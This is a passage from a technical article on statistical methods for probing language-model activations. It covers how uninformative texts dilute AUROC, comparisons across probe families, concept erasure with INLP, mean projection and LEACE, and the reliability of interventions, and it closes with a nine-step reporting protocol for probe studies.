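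These calculations assume that the probe has found the best direction. On synthetic data, trained probes needed a share of informative texts 2 to 2.5 times as large as the formula predicts. Having too few training labels can have a larger effect. Even if every text is informative, the earlier approximation for the mass-mean probe gives an AUROC of only 0.54 for a separation of 1 with 3,584 coordinates and 300 training labels, compared with 0.76 for the best direction. A test on 300 held-out examples would then detect the signal only about a third of the time.

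### Curvature

Hai and Li also derive a limit for classes that lie on a curved surface. A linear probe depends on straight-line distances, which can be much shorter than distances along the surface. Two points on opposite sides of the Earth are 20,000 km apart along the surface but less than 13,000 km apart through the centre. On a sphere of curvature κ, which has a radius of 1/√κ, no two points are more than 2/√κ apart in a straight line. The AUROC of a linear probe therefore can't exceed about

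Φ(√2 / (σ√κ)),

where σ is the spread within each class along the line between them. If the radius and the spread are both 1, the ceiling is 0.92, however far apart the classes are along the surface.

Using a nonlinear probe to follow the surface did not get past this ceiling in simulations with noise in every direction. Neither a small neural network nor a support vector machine with a curved boundary did better than the linear probe. Even a method given the exact sphere scored 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe, because the noise had blurred the positions on the surface. Hai and Li tested the ceiling only on synthetic spheres, and their method of estimating curvature is off by 20% to 30%. Curvature could therefore explain a low score on a language model, but nobody has shown that it does in any particular case.

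### How well the law fits language models

Hai and Li tested the law on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence was informative, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000, even though the estimated separation ranged from 8 to 40. A perfect score on such sentences therefore can't show which model represents gender more strongly. When 30% of the 300 sentences were informative, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

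They estimated *s* once for each combination, using only informative sentences, then predicted the AUROC for nine values of α. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst one, BERT on gender. Most measured values were below the predictions, as one would expect from probes trained on few informative examples.

The close fit is good evidence that uninformative texts dilute a probe's score in this way, but weak evidence that the clusters are Gaussian. When *s* is above 6.6, the law is within 0.005 of ½ + α(2−α)/2, which does not depend on the model. Any two widely separated clusters with the uninformative texts between them would give nearly the same curve, whatever their shape.

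The power calculation therefore depends on the same assumptions as LDA. If the two classes differ by an exclusive-or, *s* is zero, and the calculation implies that no number of examples would reveal a difference, although QDA could find it easily.

The assumption that neutral texts carry no information also fails for ordinary text. A probe trained on explicitly gendered sentences ranked neutral sentences about professions by each profession's stereotypical gender, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. This didn't affect the main experiment, because Hai and Li had given the neutral sentences random labels. When they made 75% of these labels match the stereotype, the AUROC at small α levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 rather than falling to 0.5.

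### Agreement and disagreement between probe families

Hai and Li test the Gaussian model by comparing the measured AUROC with Φ(*s*/√2), the highest value possible under LDA's assumptions when every text is informative. A linear probe may score below this because of outliers, curvature, uninformative texts or too few training labels. If a nonlinear probe reliably scores above it, the Gaussian model with a shared covariance must be wrong.

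Suppose only 30% of the texts are informative, with *s* equal to 8 for those texts, and a researcher doesn't know this. The separation computed from all the texts is 1.15, because the mixture of clusters widens each class. A Gaussian model with that separation predicts an AUROC of 0.79, but the best possible probe reaches only 0.75. The researcher could infer from this gap that the classes aren't Gaussian, but not why. The gap is also hard to detect with 300 test examples, because the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.03.

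The test also requires a careful estimate of *s*. On pure noise with 768 coordinates and 300 examples, the obvious estimate averaged 3.24 instead of zero, which would predict an AUROC of 0.99. Hai and Li estimate the mean difference separately on each half of the data and combine the two estimates, so that random errors mostly cancel. This reduced the average to 0.50, which still predicts an AUROC of 0.64. If *s* is above 4, the test is of little use for linear probes, because the predicted AUROC is already above 0.997.

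How probe families disagree can help explain why they disagree. If LDA does much better than the mass-mean probe on held-out data, the coordinates are probably strongly correlated within the classes. If a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one with plenty of data, the information may have a nonlinear form, or the probe may be computing the answer itself, which control tasks can help to check. If the linear probe does better, the nonlinear one probably had too few labels. In 72 comparisons on the six language models, Hai and Li's linear probes detected a signal in 69 cases, small neural networks in 53, and support vector machines with curved boundaries in 46. A researcher who used only these support vector machines would have missed the signal in at least 23 cases where a linear probe found it.

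Agreement between probe families is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the families often share a flaw in their training data. Nearly all the linear probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested scored instruction-following as truth, and all six probes that Moustafa and colleagues transferred gave reversed scores on the knowledge reports. More families trained on the same examples would probably have made the mistake look better confirmed. Agreement on a null result is also weaker evidence, because uninformative texts limit all classifiers.

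Agreement between probe families shows that a conclusion doesn't depend on an assumption that only one of them makes. The agreement is more convincing if the probes were also trained on different data, and if the test data separate the property being probed from whatever usually accompanies it.

### Removing what a probe finds

Even perfect probe accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the information, so researchers have to change the activations to find out. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probe accuracies of at least 99.9% at every layer of two models that process text and images. In one model, changing a single direction at layer 5 had the intended effect, but in the other, changing one or several directions in the layers studied did not.

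Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They used iterative null-space projection (INLP) to remove directions until a new linear classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, to check whether losing the label information explained the worse predictions.

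Elazar and colleagues found that a probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word started a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. But removing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words unchanged at 94%. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced it to 62%, compared with 90% after removing random directions. Across six properties, they found no significant correlation between the probe's accuracy and how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy, though six is too few to rule out a correlation.

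The result for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, is harder to interpret. Removing information about them reduced BERT's accuracy to 7%, but removing random directions reduced it to 12%. INLP had removed a nominal 738 directions from activations with 768 coordinates, so little was left for the model to use.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments with two gentler methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection removes the directions between class means. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also takes the covariance into account. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after each removal, with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. BERT's accuracy without any removal was 94.1%.

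| Removed property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so those results don't show that BERT uses the information. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, so BERT seems to use all three properties. How much it appears to rely on them depends on the method. Removing grammatical relations reduced its accuracy by 15 percentage points with mean projection and by 7 with LEACE.

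### Why an intervention inherits a probe family

An eraser removes the information a particular kind of probe can find. Anything this kind of probe misses stays in the activations, and any other information along the removed direction disappears too.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all the class means are equal. A linear probe's average score within a class equals its score at the class mean. With a convex loss, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss. So if the class means are equal, the probe does no better than one that gives every example the same score.

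For two classes, let Δ be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and *w* the LDA direction. Mean projection and LEACE replace an activation *x* with

*x* − Δ (Δ·(*x* − μ)) / (Δ·Δ) and *x* − Δ (*w*·(*x* − μ)) / (*w*·Δ).

Both methods move the activation along Δ until the class means coincide. Mean projection uses the mass-mean probe to set how far the activation moves, while LEACE uses LDA. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of erasing a concept along a steering direction is the same as LEACE if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The mass-mean probe is optimal under the same sort of assumption.

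In the earlier two-dimensional example, truth raised only the first coordinate, longer sentences raised both, and the two coordinates had a correlation of 0.8 within each class. Mean projection sets the first coordinate to a constant, which also deletes its information about sentence length. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, plus a constant, and so preserves much of the information about length. If the model uses the first coordinate to track length, mean projection could damage the model's output even if the model makes no use of truth, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of information about truth.

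Neither method changes a concept encoded as an exclusive-or, because the class means are already equal. *LEACE* acknowledges that erasure prevents a model from using a concept only if the probe family is expressive enough relative to the model. Language models are nonlinear, so a model that works normally after linear erasure may still be using the concept in another form. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from each of BERT's first seven layers in turn. Probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, so much of the information had survived or the later layers had rebuilt it.

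In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a nonlinear probe can still find after LEACE. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' embeddings of face photographs. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, but the theorem guarantees that score, so it can't be used to judge how well the erasure worked. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90.

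He and colleagues also erased the presence of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays. Doctors often use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the two are strongly associated. After erasure, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. When they instead removed only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.865. Most of its original loss therefore came from erasing information about the diagnosis along with the tube.

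The choice of eraser can also change conclusions about where a model uses information. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on each layer of BERT, erasure had the largest effect at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed only 17. In LLaMA-7B, erasing parts of speech at every layer with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no visible effect. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that uses only token frequencies.

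A nonlinear eraser removes more than a linear one, but what it removes still depends on the probe family it was designed against. *LEACE* cites evidence that erasers designed against one kind of nonlinear probe often fail against another. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes an autoencoder that guarantees complete erasure if the whole population meets certain conditions, but a finite sample can't fully verify them. Interventions with no limit on their form have the opposite problem of being too flexible. Sutter and colleagues proved that such interventions can make almost any algorithm appear to fit a network.

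### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared linear and nonlinear interventions on BERT. The model had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door". The interventions targeted the number of the subject ("boy") and were supposed to leave the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys") unchanged.

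Canby and colleagues checked the results with separate validation probes trained on other sentences. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the subject comes to the intended result. Selectivity here measures how little its output for the other noun changes, unlike Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which is a comparison with random labels. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention scores well only if both are high. The table gives the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

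| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear change to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear change to the opposite value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear change to the opposite value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear change to the opposite value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

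Stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective. The nonlinear methods adjust the activation until a neural-network probe's prediction changes. In the last layer, this also disturbed the other noun's number, but in layers 1 to 9 these methods were more reliable than AlterRep. Canby and colleagues suggest that early layers may encode number less linearly. That would fit the results, but the results come from one grammatical task in a small model.

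AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves activations to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions, so the classifiers alone can't explain AlterRep's much higher completeness. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural. Removing number therefore gives the validation probe activations unlike any it was trained on, and the low completeness of INLP and RLACE may partly reflect the probe's failure on them. Linear validation probes gave similar results, but they had the same problem.

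*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied these measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. It reports that its own method was generally at least as reliable as AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, although FGSM was more selective on one set of sentences. The scores still depend on validation probes, so side effects that these probes can't detect, or that affect untested properties, wouldn't lower them.

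### A reporting protocol

Researchers have to choose a probe family, but they can report enough for readers to judge how much the choice affects the conclusions. Each step below guards against a particular error.

1. Define the family before looking at the test results, including the layers, tokens, training objective and penalty, and the way they were chosen. Otherwise readers may mistake information that is usable by one kind of probe for a property of the model alone.

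2. Estimate the share of informative inputs and calculate the power for the smallest separation that would matter. This catches null results from datasets that were too small or too diluted.

3. Add an artificial signal of known strength to the activations and check whether the complete procedure finds it. Unlike the power formula, this also catches a shortage of training labels and mistakes in the code.

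4. Fit at least a mass-mean probe, a regularised LDA, a logistic regression and one nonlinear probe, and plot their scores against the number of labels. This catches verdicts that depend on one assumption about the covariance or the boundary, and comparisons that another thousand labels would reverse.

5. Repeat the analysis with random labels, with the text alone and with a copy of the network that has random weights. The first catches memorisation and the second catches cues that anyone could read in the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the third as a test of whether a finding depends on what the network learned.

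6. Test on data where the property and its usual companions come apart, such as right answers in the wrong format, and report each dataset separately. This catches flaws that all families learned from the same training data. It also keeps scores above and below 0.5 from cancelling out in an average.

7. For a monitor, report recall at the false positive rate that its users can tolerate, and count both per response or both per transcript. This catches probes with a high AUROC that would miss most cases in practice.

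8. Before claiming that a model uses information, intervene with at least two methods, compare each with random directions of the same number, and restore the correct labels. This catches damage to other information. After an erasure, train a new nonlinear probe and test it on new data, to catch information that a linear eraser left behind.

9. State the verdict no more broadly than the tests allow. With 300 held-out examples and the best possible direction, a test has 80% power to detect a separation of about 0.3 if every input is informative, but only of about 1 if 30% are. A null result from such a dataset rules out much less in the second case, and if the procedure also missed the artificial signal from step 3, the right verdict is "inconclusive".
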